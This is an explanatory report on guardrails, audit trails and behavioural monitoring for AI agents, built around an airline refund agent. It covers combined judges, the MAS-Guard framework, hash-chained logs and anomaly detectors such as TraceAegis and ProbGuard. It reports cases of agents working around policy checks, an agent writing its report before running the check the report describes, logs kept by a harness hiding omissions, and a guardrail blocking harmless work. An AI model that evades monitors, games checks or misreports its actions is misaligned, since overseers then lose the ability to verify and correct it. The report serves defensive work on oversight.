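Yang expresses such results as a number of equivalent independent guardrails, n = ln P / ln g, where P is the share of harmful actions that every guardrail missed and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For two guardrails, n is 2 if their misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same actions. For the two judges in the table, n is about 1.3. Across all pairs, n was between 1.2 and 1.6 for two judges and between 1.8 and 2.1 for the rules combined with a judge.

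This is likely because the rules match patterns while the judges all interpret meaning, so an action that misleads one judge tends to mislead another. Some actions are also harder to judge. Yang could attribute between 32% and 62% of the judges' overlap to this difficulty, depending on the method, and the rest has no established cause.

A guardrail's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to a combination. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught no harmful actions that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, but it caught two or three of those missed by each group.

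In these figures, a verdict of "review", which sends the action to a person, counts as a miss. If it counts as a catch, the crude list helped only one of the four groups. One judge returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, and Yang found that switching these from misses to catches reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right choice depends on whether anyone reviews the case properly. People readily approve agents' requests, so a deployer should not count every escalation as a catch.

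The near-independence of rules and judges may not hold everywhere. Yang also developed AgentTrust, whose rules had been tuned or patched on two of the three collections. On the third, the rules alone missed 53% of harmful actions. In a further test on someone else's collection, where every guardrail missed most harmful actions, the rules' overlap with the judges was about midway between the level expected from independence and complete overlap. No one tried to get past the guardrails in any of these tests.

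The airline can measure the overlap by running refunds known to be wrong through every guardrail and counting those that all of them miss. It needs many cases, because even if 100 wrong refunds produce no joint miss, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Based on the study, though, the airline can reasonably start by assuming that a second check on refunds should work differently from the first, and that a second judge will probably add less than its accuracy suggests.

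### MAS-Guard's single policy framework

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) combines guardrails inside each agent with guardrails on the messages between agents. The layer inside each agent has three model-based checks. Two look for instructions planted in users' messages and in tool results, and the third tests whether a tool call that could change something serves the user's purpose.

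For the system layer, the application's owner writes an Agent Charter for each role. A charter states the agent's task, the message formats it may receive and send, the content and topics it must avoid, and its permitted capabilities. A separate configuration, the Control Plane, lists the allowed routes between agents and sets a default for unlisted routes. The airline's charter for its baggage agent could forbid sending passport numbers, and a route rule could stop the coding agent from messaging the customer-service agent. Messages on allowed routes must still pass the content checks.

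Every check leads to one of four decisions. "Allow" lets the event continue, "reflection" gives the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, "confirmation" asks the user to confirm, and "block" stops the event. When checks return different decisions, the strictest one applies, without a vote or another model to arbitrate. In the experiments, the three local checks never conflicted because each examines a different kind of event. Conflicts could arise only when the system layer evaluated the same event as a local check.

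Kachuee and colleagues tested the framework on six benchmarks, four of which involved several agents. The attacks included planted instructions, leaks of private data and harmful tool calls.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with MAS-Guard | Score on harmless tasks, without and with MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.1%, 4.8% | 50.0%, 48.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 30.6%, 4.2% | 50.7%, 50.2% |
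| Grok 4.3 | 30.9%, 8.8% | 59.0%, 58.4% |

The averages depend on the mix of benchmarks. About 45% of the successful attacks on the unguarded GPT-5.6 agent came from one benchmark, where an attack succeeds if it makes the model waste computing power on reasoning. MAS-Guard stopped all of those. On the remaining benchmarks, it still cut the success rate from about 23% to 7%.

With GPT-5.6, the local checks alone cut the share of attacks that succeeded to 7.8%, and the charters' topic checks alone cut it to 21.7%. Together they cut it to 5.1%, slightly below the 6.2% expected if they had reduced attacks independently, because they were strong on different benchmarks. In one case, a request to prepare a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's records. The local checks allowed it, but the charter check blocked it because the agent had no authority to expand the task.

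Code-based checks on routes, formats and capabilities added little. Alone, they reduced the attack success rate only to 26.4%, because most attacks used permitted routes and ordinary messages. This result does not contradict the case for rule-based guardrails on tool calls, because none of these checks resembles the airline's refund rule. The local check on tool calls ignores an application's business rules, so it would not replace the refund rule either.

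MAS-Guard also had some advantages in the experiments that a deployer may lack. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the charters from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases, which were separate from the test cases. For a privacy benchmark, a program filled in each case's charter with the exact data the agent could and couldn't share. When the framework requested confirmation, no user was there to answer, so the action did not go ahead. Real users approve most requests, so some of those actions would proceed in deployment.

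The strictest-wins rule also lets any single check block legitimate work. In one harmless case, the charter check blocked a request for a document that contained only permitted data. Little legitimate work was lost overall here, but the loss could be larger with other guardrails. In the same experiments, AgentDoG, used alone to block actions during a run, cut the GPT-5.6 agent's score on harmless tasks from 50.0% to 25.5%. For example, it blocked a web search for the name of the Zodiac killer. A strictest-wins system that included such a guardrail would inherit its false alarms as well as its correct blocks.

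### Cost, delay and responsibility

Suppose the airline's refund rule takes 10 milliseconds and two judges take 800 and 1,200. Running all three checks in sequence delays an allowed refund by about two seconds. Running them in parallel cuts the delay to 1.2 seconds, but the airline pays for both judges even when the rule has already blocked the refund. If the rule settles half the cases and one 800-millisecond judge handles the rest, the average delay is 410 milliseconds. Savings can grow if the judge's decisions lead to new rules. In simulated traffic, AgentTrust created such rules automatically, and the share of actions that needed its judge fell from 50% to 44%.

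Adding guardrails also makes it more likely that at least one is unavailable. If each of five guardrails is unavailable for 0.1% of calls, and their outages don't overlap, at least one is unavailable for about 0.5% of calls. MAS-Guard fails open, letting the action proceed, if its checks exceed an optional deadline. That behaviour would not suit issue_refund.

The effect on responsibility is harder to measure. People who run one guardrail may accept more misses because they expect another to catch them. Suppose two teams each run a judge that misses 10% of wrong refunds, and both relax their thresholds after complaints until each judge misses 20%. If the errors were independent, the share of wrong refunds that both judges miss would rise from 1% to 4%. With a correlation of 0.43, the median that Yang found between judges when escalations counted as misses, it would rise from 4.9% to 10.9%.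 The airline would then miss slightly more wrong refunds with two relaxed judges than with one of the original judges.

To prevent this, the airline can assign each requirement to one guardrail and one responsible person, and set that guardrail's acceptable miss rate as if it were the only one. The person responsible for the refund rule would then have to explain every refund for a flown flight that the rule misses, even if the judge catches it.

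The owner can do that only if the system records each guardrail's verdict separately. If the sequence stops at the first block, there are no verdicts from the later checks, so the airline should sometimes run them all on the same refund. MAS-Guard has a "shadow mode" that logs decisions without enforcing them. The airline could use a mode like this to measure how often a new judge's verdicts match those of the existing checks before letting it block anything.

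## What must an audit trail record, and when can it be trusted?

Suppose an auditor checks in October whether the airline's agent broke the refund rule in August. The airline logged every tool call, but the auditor can tell only if the log contains the facts the rule depends on. The auditor also needs some reason to believe that nobody has changed the log since August.

### Five conditions for an audit

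Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor's finding has five parts: the action, its circumstances, whether the action complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and how well the record is protected. Each part depends on one condition, and they propose two measures for each.

| Condition | What the auditor has to establish | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What the agent did | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for each |
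| Coverage of the whole run | What led up to the action, including retries and approvals | Share of the run's phases in the record; amount of the run that is missing |
| Checkable policies | Whether the action complied | Share of policies that the record can settle; delay between a violation and the point when the record can reveal it |
| Attribution of responsibility | Who or what caused the action | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered |
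| Integrity of evidence | Whether anyone could have altered the record | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

Both measures in each row are useful because a log can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a refund involves four relevant actions: authentication, the booking lookup, a supervisor's approval and the payment. A log that lists the three tool calls but not the approval covers 75% of the actions. If an auditor needs each call's name, arguments, result and time, and the log keeps only the name and time, it has half the necessary fields. Similarly, a log that covers 90% of a run's phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

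These measures are hard to apply in practice. Calculating the share of actions that were logged requires knowing how many took place, which the log alone can't establish. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with phases, since an approval missing from the log may have gone unrecorded or may never have happened. They suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase. They also let each deployer decide what score is good enough but don't advise on how to choose it.

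It is unclear how many agents meet the five conditions. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings. This is weak evidence about audit trails, because most of the findings concern tools that accept unchecked input. A later version of the same scanner produced 680 findings on another project, and automatic sorting marked 90% of those as likely false alarms. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of traces that would reveal tampering, although it covers published research more than companies' private systems.

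### How one missing field can defeat a large log

Nian and colleagues prove that a single missing field can make a policy impossible to check. An auditor can reach a verdict only if the steps that bear on the policy, taken together, let the auditor recover every field the policy depends on. If even one field is missing from all of those steps, the result is "undecidable" (⊥) rather than "comply" or "violate". The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and the researchers say it is "not a deep result".

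At 2,000 refunds a week, the airline's log would contain about 104,000 refunds after a year. Each entry might give the customer, booking number, amount, time and version of the agent. But if the log omits the flight's status, the auditor can't use it to check whether any of those refunds followed the refund rule, and adding twenty fields about other matters wouldn't help.

The airline might be able to fill the gap from another database that records when each plane departed. That would show whether a refund broke the rule, but not whether get_booking had given the agent an old status. The log should therefore keep the value the agent received.

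A deployer can avoid this problem by listing the facts that each rule in its policies depends on and logging those facts. This works for rules that a program can check. An auditor can't determine from any single field whether a broken seat was "a serious failure of service", but if the log records who made that judgement and on what evidence, the auditor at least knows whom to ask.

### A sample record of the refund

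Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight groups of fields for each action. They cover the call that the model proposed, the guardrails' verdicts, any human approval, the call that actually ran, its effects, the information it relied on, the software versions, and any agent that delegated the work. For the airline, a record might look like this:

```
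record:           r-0007, run 5512
time:             14 August 2026, 10:22:41
written by:       refund gateway
agent:            customer-service 2.4
requested by:     customer C-2081 (authenticated in r-0002)
proposed call:    issue_refund, booking QX7K2M, £180
evidence:         get_booking returned status "flown" (r-0003)
policy:           refund rule, version 7
verdict:          allow, under the exception for failed service
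approver:         supervisor S-114, for this booking and amount (r-0006)
earlier attempt:  blocked at 10:19:03, flight flown, no approval (r-0005)
executed call:    same as proposed
result:           £180 paid, reference P-88301
previous hash:    9c41
```

The auditor can use the policy version to see which form of the refund rule was in force that day. The proposed and executed calls have separate lines because a guardrail may rewrite a call before the harness runs it.

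Without the log line for the earlier attempt, the refund would look like a simple approval. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the content and gets approval on its second try. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules throughout or found a way around them. In the refund case, the auditor can see that the agent tried again only after the supervisor had approved.

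The sample combines facts from before and after the payment. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft log format, instead requires two entries when a high-risk system moves money, one before the payment to record the decision and one afterwards to record the result. An entry written only after the payment can't prove that the check came first.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the guardrail's decision about it. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct entry. The researchers chose the failure and the query, so the difference may be smaller in a real investigation.

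### Who wrote the approval?

The approver line is only as reliable as the system that wrote it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window before one such email went out. But under the policy, only approvals held by a separate authorisation server count, and that server's complete log has none for this email, so the email violated the policy.

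The airline should likewise have a separate system record the supervisor's approval, with the booking number and amount. Otherwise, an approval for "a refund" could appear to cover a different customer or a larger sum. Even a good record doesn't show what the supervisor understood, and people often approve agents' requests without much scrutiny.

### What a hash chain reveals

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code. If anyone changes the data, even by one character, the code will almost certainly be different. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces codes of 64 characters, but this example uses invented four-character ones. The log links three entries from the refund run as follows:

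1. Entry r-0005 describes the blocked attempt and includes the hash of r-0004. The recorder computes a hash of the whole of r-0005 and gets a1f3.
2. Entry r-0006 describes the supervisor's approval and includes a1f3. Its own hash is 9c41.
3. Entry r-0007 describes the refund and includes 9c41. Its hash is e25b, which goes into r-0008.

In symbols, hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁), where rᵢ is the content of entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The first entry has no predecessor, so the prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fixed value "GENESIS" in place of the previous hash.

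If someone later changes the verdict in r-0005 from "block" to "allow", the entry's hash changes from a1f3 to 4d88, but r-0006 still contains a1f3. A program that recomputes the hashes in order will report the mismatch. If the person also updates r-0006 to match, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one in r-0007. To hide the edit, the person has to recompute every later entry. The same check detects entries that have been removed from the middle or swapped.

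The newest entry in a hash-chained log is the least protected. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and swapped entries at ten places in a simulated log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain detected every swap, but only nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the final entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash.

### How the log's owner could rebuild the chain

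A hash chain doesn't stop someone who can rewrite the whole log. An administrator at the airline could alter r-0005, recompute everything after it and produce a chain that passes every check. At the recording time of about 48 microseconds per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, rebuilding a million entries would take less than a minute.

Digital signatures help to prevent this. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code that anyone can verify with a matching public key. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: logs whose entries people can change undetected (level 0), logs that only allow additions (level 1), hash chains (level 2) and signed records (level 3). Level 3 doesn't stop the airline from rewriting its own records if it holds the secret key, because it can sign a rebuilt chain as easily as the original. Nian and colleagues also point out that signing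 an old log protects it from then on but can't show whether anyone had already changed it.

The airline can solve the problem by sending its latest hash to an outside auditor every hour. A rebuilt chain will then not match the hashes the auditor already holds. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a similar log for robots, notes that the interval determines how much recent history someone could remove without immediate detection. It suggests that high-risk systems send a hash after every privileged action. The airline could do that for large refunds and send hashes hourly for everything else.

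Bindschaedler and colleagues store their hashes on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. They group entries into batches of 100 and publish one 32-byte code per batch. In their tests, only this arrangement exposed a second version of the log with its own valid chain. They estimate that it costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. But they did not test any other outside service, and they acknowledge that a trusted timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have agreed on one. For an airline that already has an outside auditor, a blockchain seems unnecessary.

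### Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

Hashes protect the entries in a log, but they cannot detect an action that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao cites a preprint in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

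Zhao explains why signing a log can't fix omissions. If an airline's log for August contains 8,000 proper refunds, it would look the same had the agent also paid an improper refund that never reached the log. An auditor who reads only that log therefore can't justifiably conclude that every refund complied.

The auditor therefore needs a record that the agent and its team don't write, such as the payment company's statement. Every refund on the statement should have an entry in the log, and every paid refund in the log should appear on the statement. The first comparison finds missing entries and the second finds invented ones. (A payment made outside every recorded route could still escape both.)

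For deployments with stronger identity checks, Sharif recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the log. He argues that such a component "has no incentive to omit or alter records". That is true of the software, but the people who run it may have one if they also answer for the agent's mistakes. The airline could have its finance department control the refund log, or at least keep a copy.

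Zhao also recommends that, before anyone examines the evidence, a company specify the policy and its version, the actions and period that a claim covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, "Our agent follows the refund rule" is too vague to audit, and "Every refund the agent paid in August complied with version 7 of the refund rule" is much better if the airline also names the refund log, the approval system and the payment statement as the evidence.

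Such a claim is easier to disprove than to support. One refund for a flown flight disproves it if the complete approval log contains no approval for that refund. To support it, the auditor has to match every refund on the payment statement to evidence that the refund complied. If a server failure has destroyed an hour of approval records, the auditor can't tell whether the refunds that depended on them complied. The auditor should report the lost records but shouldn't treat those refunds as violations, since the approvals may have existed.

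### What recording costs

Nian and colleagues measured Aegis, a system that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. An airline customer wouldn't notice this delay, since a language model often takes seconds to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

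The 1.2% represents only six calls, so the true rate on similar calls could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 2.6%. Some of the researchers reporting these results also built Aegis, and they ask for independent replication. The false alarms come from Aegis's checks on the calls, so a system that only keeps records would have none.

Other groups' results suggest that most of the 8.3 milliseconds is not due to the record itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues report a median of about 0.05 milliseconds per entry, and *AuditWeave* (2026) reports 0.02 for another recording tool. Both figures come from the tools' own developers. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise attributes most of the delay in such systems to scanning content and running model-based checks.

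A small agent's log takes up little storage. Sharif estimates that 10,000 entries a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year. At 512 bytes per entry, the figure in *Agent Flight Recorder*, a million runs a day with a thousand entries each would add about half a terabyte every day. Full documents and screenshots need much more space, which is a reason to store them separately and put only their hashes in the log.

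### Is the model's written reasoning evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not reflect what led to the action. Suppose the airline's model wrote "the flight has not left yet, so a refund is due" just before it proposed the refund. An investigator who compared that sentence with the status "flown" would suspect that the model had misread the status, but the model may have proposed the refund for another reason. OpenAI similarly warns that the reasoning of its gpt-oss-safeguard models can contain invented content.

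The auditor doesn't need the agent's reasoning to decide whether the refund broke the rule, because that depends on the flight's status, the payment and any approval, however convincing or confused the agent's explanation is. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish information that influences an action from evidence that supports it. If an old note wrongly records that the customer missed her flight, it might cause the agent to pay her, but it doesn't justify the refund.

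Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their records because its form varies between models and versions, it may contain private or proprietary information, and a model's provider may prohibit customers from logging it. Sharif's format allows a hash of the reasoning instead. If someone has kept the text, the hash can help show that it is the same text the recorder received, but not that it accurately explains the decision.

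The airline could reasonably keep the reasoning for a short time, where its contract allows, to help engineers find faults. It should base compliance findings on tool calls, their results and approvals.

### Privacy and retention

A detailed audit trail contains a lot of personal information. The refund record connects a customer to a flight and a payment, and the authentication record might include her date of birth. Nian and colleagues recognise that this conflicts with the legal principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary, but don't work out how to reconcile the two.

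Sharif proposes banning raw inputs and outputs from the log and storing their hashes instead. This brings back the problem of the missing field, because the log would contain a hash of get_booking's response but not the word "flown". The auditor could check the refund rule only if the airline stored the response separately for as long as it kept the log.

Hashing alone also doesn't protect data that is easy to guess. Even if nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data, as Sharif writes, someone can hash each guess and check for a match. There are only about 36,500 possible dates of birth in a century, so a computer could hash all of them almost instantly. Mixing a secret value into the data before hashing would prevent this.

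Encryption keeps the full details available to people with permission. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so the airline could let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand. But the system derives those keys from a single batch key, and anyone who obtains it can read every entry in the batch. To erase one customer's entry for good, the airline would therefore have to re-encrypt any entries it wants to keep and then destroy the batch key. The researchers don't claim that deleting entries this way satisfies European data protection law in every case.

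If the airline deletes an entry from a hash chain, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. Sharif's format replaces the deleted entry with a "tombstone" that records the reason for the deletion and the original hash, so a verifier can accept the break. A dishonest administrator could use the same method to remove the record of an embarrassing refund, so someone outside the team that runs the agent should approve each deletion.

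Sharif recommends keeping logs for at least 12 months for systems that are high-risk under the EU AI Act and six months for others. He says the Act's minimum for high-risk systems is six months, unless another law sets a different period. The airline should also consider how long customers and banks have to dispute a payment, so that it doesn't delete logs before a dispute arrives.

### Standards and legal duties

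Many companies already collect technical logs with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing how a request moves through a software system. It divides the work into spans, which are timed operations such as tool calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests sending audit records through existing tracing systems as spans. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that ordinary tracing is designed for a setting where one cooperative organisation both writes and reads the logs, and the operator can change them. The airline could therefore collect its records with OpenTelemetry, but it would have to add the hashes and the outside copy itself.

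Standards written for agents are still drafts. The second version of Sharif's format, dated 19 August 2026, is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The IETF's website listed the first version, from March, as an individual draft with no assigned route to publication. A supplier that advertises compliance with the format is therefore not complying with an IETF standard.

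The draft is also unreliable on the law. It gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties, but the EU has since postponed that date. It describes the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 as covering the life cycle of AI systems, whereas Zhao lists it as a logging standard that had reached its final draft by late August. A European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in September.

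Other IETF proposals address the connections between organisations. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a working group on tracing who asked an agent to act and with what authority. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), updated in September, is a draft design for this tracing. According to Zhao, an existing IETF working group also has a draft on agents' identities that requires logs to reveal tampering. However, the draft's minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would show that the airline's agent called issue_refund, but not for which booking or how much.

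The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, changed when this duty starts. Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The human oversight duty starts on the same dates.

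An agent that refunds airline tickets probably falls outside both groups, so the airline would keep an audit trail mainly for its own accounts and for disputes with customers. If the airline later used an agent to screen cabin crew applications, the logging duty would probably apply. But Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so the airline would still have to work out which facts its hiring rules depend on and make sure the log contains them.

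## How does a behavioural baseline show that an agent has changed?

The audit trail lets the airline examine one refund in detail. To tell whether the agent has changed, staff have to compare many runs with a baseline. They can look for a single odd run or a gradual change across thousands, but most alerts may be false.

### From user profiles to system calls

The idea of a behavioural baseline comes from computer security. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed keeping statistical profiles of each user's normal activity, such as login frequency and processing time. Software would compare new activity with the profile and report large departures. One of Denning's tests uses the average and the standard deviation, a measure of how much past values vary. If a clerk opens about 20 files a day with a standard deviation of 5, software with a limit of three standard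 deviations would flag any day with more than 35.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of people. They recorded a program's system calls and moved a short window along the record to build a baseline of which calls came one, two or more places after each call. In their worked example, a record of eight calls contains 18 of these pairs. Replacing one call creates four pairs that are missing from the baseline, a mismatch of 22%.

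The researchers built the baseline for the mail program sendmail from 112 artificial messages, chosen to cover as many normal variations as possible. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but about 1,500 different pairs of calls. With a window of six calls, other programs differed from this baseline in 5% to 32% of comparisons, and successful attacks on sendmail differed in 0.3% to 4.2%. The researchers had not tried the method on a mail server in regular use, so its false-alarm rate in practice was unknown. They also expected the method to miss an intruder who used somebody else's account, because the programs would then make their usual calls.

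Forrest and colleagues thought the method would suit many programs because most programs' code is static and makes system calls at fixed places. An agent is less regular because the model chooses each step as it runs, so the same request from two customers may lead to different sequences of tool calls. A baseline for an agent therefore has to allow for more variation, for instance by recording how often one step follows another, which Forrest and colleagues also suggested as future work for programs.

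### What the airline could measure

Almost anything in the audit trail can go into a baseline. The values below are invented.

| Feature | Normal value | Change worth examining |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used | 4% of runs issue a refund | 7% do |
| Order of calls | A booking lookup comes before a refund | A refund without a lookup |
| Arguments | Few refunds are close to £200 | Many are just below £200, above which a supervisor must approve |
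| Data touched | One or two bookings per run | 30 bookings opened for one customer |
| Cost | Four model calls per run | Eight |
| Refusals | The agent declines 5% of requests | It declines 1% |
| Escalations | 3% of runs go to staff | None do |

The last two rows are easy to overlook, because fewer refusals and escalations look like better service.

Some methods need information that the airline can't get. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes a detector called MindGuard that uses attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that reflect how strongly it connects parts of its input. A company that rents its model usually can't access these weights, but it can record tool calls and their results at its own gateway.

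### Scoring a refund without a lookup

In this made-up example, the airline collects 1,000 normal runs and counts which step follows each tool call. Every run starts with authenticate_user, and no run calls the same tool twice.

| Current step | get_booking next | cancel_ticket next | issue_refund next | Run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| authenticate_user | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| get_booking | 0 | 50 | 10 | 840 |
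| cancel_ticket | 0 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| issue_refund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

No normal run went straight from authentication to a refund, but that doesn't make it impossible. A common remedy, called smoothing, adds 1 to every count. There are five possible next steps (four tools or the end of the run), so the estimated probability that step b follows step a is:

P(b | a) = (number of times b followed a + 1) / (number of times a occurred + 5)

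For a refund straight after authentication, this gives 1/1,005, or about 0.1%. For a booking lookup, it gives 901/1,005, or about 90%.

The score of a step is −log₂ P, where P is the step's probability. A step with a probability of one half scores 1, and a step with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores about 10. A run's score is the average over all the steps after authentication, including the end of the run, so that long runs do not score highly just because they are long.

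| Tool calls in the run | Average score |
|---|---|
| Authenticate, look up, cancel, refund | 1.3 |
| Authenticate, look up, refund | 2.2 |
| Authenticate, refund | 5.1 |

With a limit of 4, the airline would get an alert only for the run that skipped the lookup. It would get no alert for the middle row, which has the same sequence as the original refund for a flown flight. That row's score is low because the same sequence also occurs when the airline has cancelled a flight and owes the customer a refund.

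The airline could improve the baseline by counting "lookup returned flown" and "lookup returned cancelled" as different steps. But someone would have to know that the flight's status matters, and an airline that knows this can write the refund rule. The baseline is more useful for catching a skipped lookup if nobody has thought to forbid it. Even then, the score depends on the sample size. If the sample grew to 10,000 runs and still contained no skipped lookup, the estimated probability of one would fall to about 0.01% and the score would rise, although the agent had behaved no differently.

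### How TraceAegis learns an agent's routine

Exact sequences make a poor baseline when several orders are equally good. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinic's agent that receives a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress. The agent can consult the orthopaedics and psychiatry tools in either order, but it should analyse the symptoms first.

TraceAegis uses past runs to work out which tools come before others and places each tool on a level. Tools on the same level can come in any order. It then splits each run into short units, such as "analyse symptoms, then consult orthopaedics". A language model compares units with the same sequence of tools and summarises when they occur, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

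TraceAegis first checks a new run for units that are not in the baseline. If it finds none, it checks whether the run's details fit the conditions. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails this second check, even if its calls come in a familiar order.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a simulated clinic agent and a simulated purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences, and half had familiar sequences with details that didn't fit. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93% of the abnormal purchasing runs. DeepSeek-V3 alone caught 78% and 76%.

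The researchers do not report false-alarm rates, but their other scores imply about 300 normal runs in each test, which allows a rough estimate. By that estimate, DeepSeek-V3 with TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 3% of normal clinic runs and 7% of purchasing runs. Across the five models tested, the rate ranged from about 1% to 36%. At 3%, the airline would get about 3,000 false alarms in 100,000 runs.

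Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's working agent, which searches software for vulnerabilities. The company's own testers staged the attacks, and TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences, including one in which the agent wrote its report before running the check the report was supposed to describe. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this exercise, so it is unclear how many ordinary runs the company's staff would also have had to examine.

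### How ProbGuard estimates the risk of harm

A baseline can also help predict where a run is heading. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, describes an agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of facts is a state, and experts mark some states as unsafe.

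ProbGuard counts how often past runs moved from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, which gives a probability of about 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard follows all the possible paths through the chain to compute the probability that a run will never reach an unsafe state. It steps in when this probability falls below a threshold θ.

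These results come from an agent using the small model GPT-4o-mini in a simulated household. "Warn" means that ProbGuard added a description of the risk to the model's prompt and let the model choose again.

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop if below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
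| Stop if below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting removed most of the unsafe behaviour, largely because the agent did much less overall. Warning the model seems the better choice for most purposes, though one run in seven was still unsafe.

The researchers also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, driving software that doesn't use a language model. With θ at 0.3, ProbGuard flagged none of the safe drives and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, though in one scenario the warning came only a hundredth of a second ahead. The longest reported warning, 38.66 seconds, came with θ at 0.7, but at that setting ProbGuard flagged every safe drive. At 0.5 it flagged 75% of them. The safe drives covered only six scenarios.

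ProbGuard treats all runs in the same state alike, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose the airline has 200 past runs in which the lookup returned "flown", and six of them ended in a refund, so the chance of staying safe from that state is 97%. ProbGuard would interrupt all 200 runs with θ at 0.98 and none with θ at 0.95. To separate the six from the rest, the state would need to include another fact, such as whether the customer has asked for money. The researchers acknowledge that a poor choice of facts can make the estimates wrong.

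They learned each chain from 30 runs, but calculated that a statistical guarantee would take at least 185, and as many as 100,000 for some household tasks. Prediction is most valuable where acting at the last moment is too late, as with a car approaching a junction. The airline has less use for an early warning because it can stop a refund just before the money leaves.

### Why most alerts can be false

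Suppose that, with the refund rule in place, 10 runs in every 100,000 still do harm. The airline issues about 2,000 refunds a week, in 4% of its runs, so 100,000 runs take about two weeks. Suppose also that a detector flags 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Over those two weeks, staff would get an average of 9.5 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. At ten minutes per alert, checking them would keep two people busy full time.

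If b is the share of runs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Because b is so small, f matters far more than d. Perfect detection would add only half a real alert. Cutting false alarms makes much more difference:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 100,000 runs | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
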